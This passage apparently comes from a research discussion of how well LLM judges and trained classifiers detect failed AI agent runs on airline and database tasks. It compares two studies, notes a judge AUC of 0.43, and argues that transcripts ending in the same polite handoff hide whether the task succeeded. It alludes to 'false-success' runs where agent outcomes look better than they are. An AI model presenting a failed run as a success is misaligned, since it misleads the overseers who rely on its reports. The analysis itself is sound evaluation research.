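Naagarajan and Streif didn't retest Advani's classifiers, and their own text detector did not learn from labeled failures, so their results don't refute the false-success study. They show that outperforming a judge is weak evidence that the judge misread the facts of a case. In the terms of the theory section, run length lowers the floor for airline runs, because it is part of the input and predicts failure. But a judge that has never seen labeled airline runs can't infer this, just as a monitor can't infer how the night team names its jobs without being told. A fairer comparison would give the judge the same labeled examples as the classifier, then test both in a new setting on successful and failed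 runs of equal length.

Naagarajan and Streif also explain judges' failures in the opposite way from Advani. Success in these tasks depends on the final state of the database, and some tasks require no change to it, so a successful run can end with the same polite handoff to a human as a failed one. When that happens, the transcript doesn't show whether the run succeeded. Their own judge, a Mistral model that saw neither the task specification nor the database, reached an AUC of 0.43.

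Both explanations may be partly right. Without the specification, a judge may not know what the database should contain at the end. But Advani's judges still did poorly in a condition that gave them this information.
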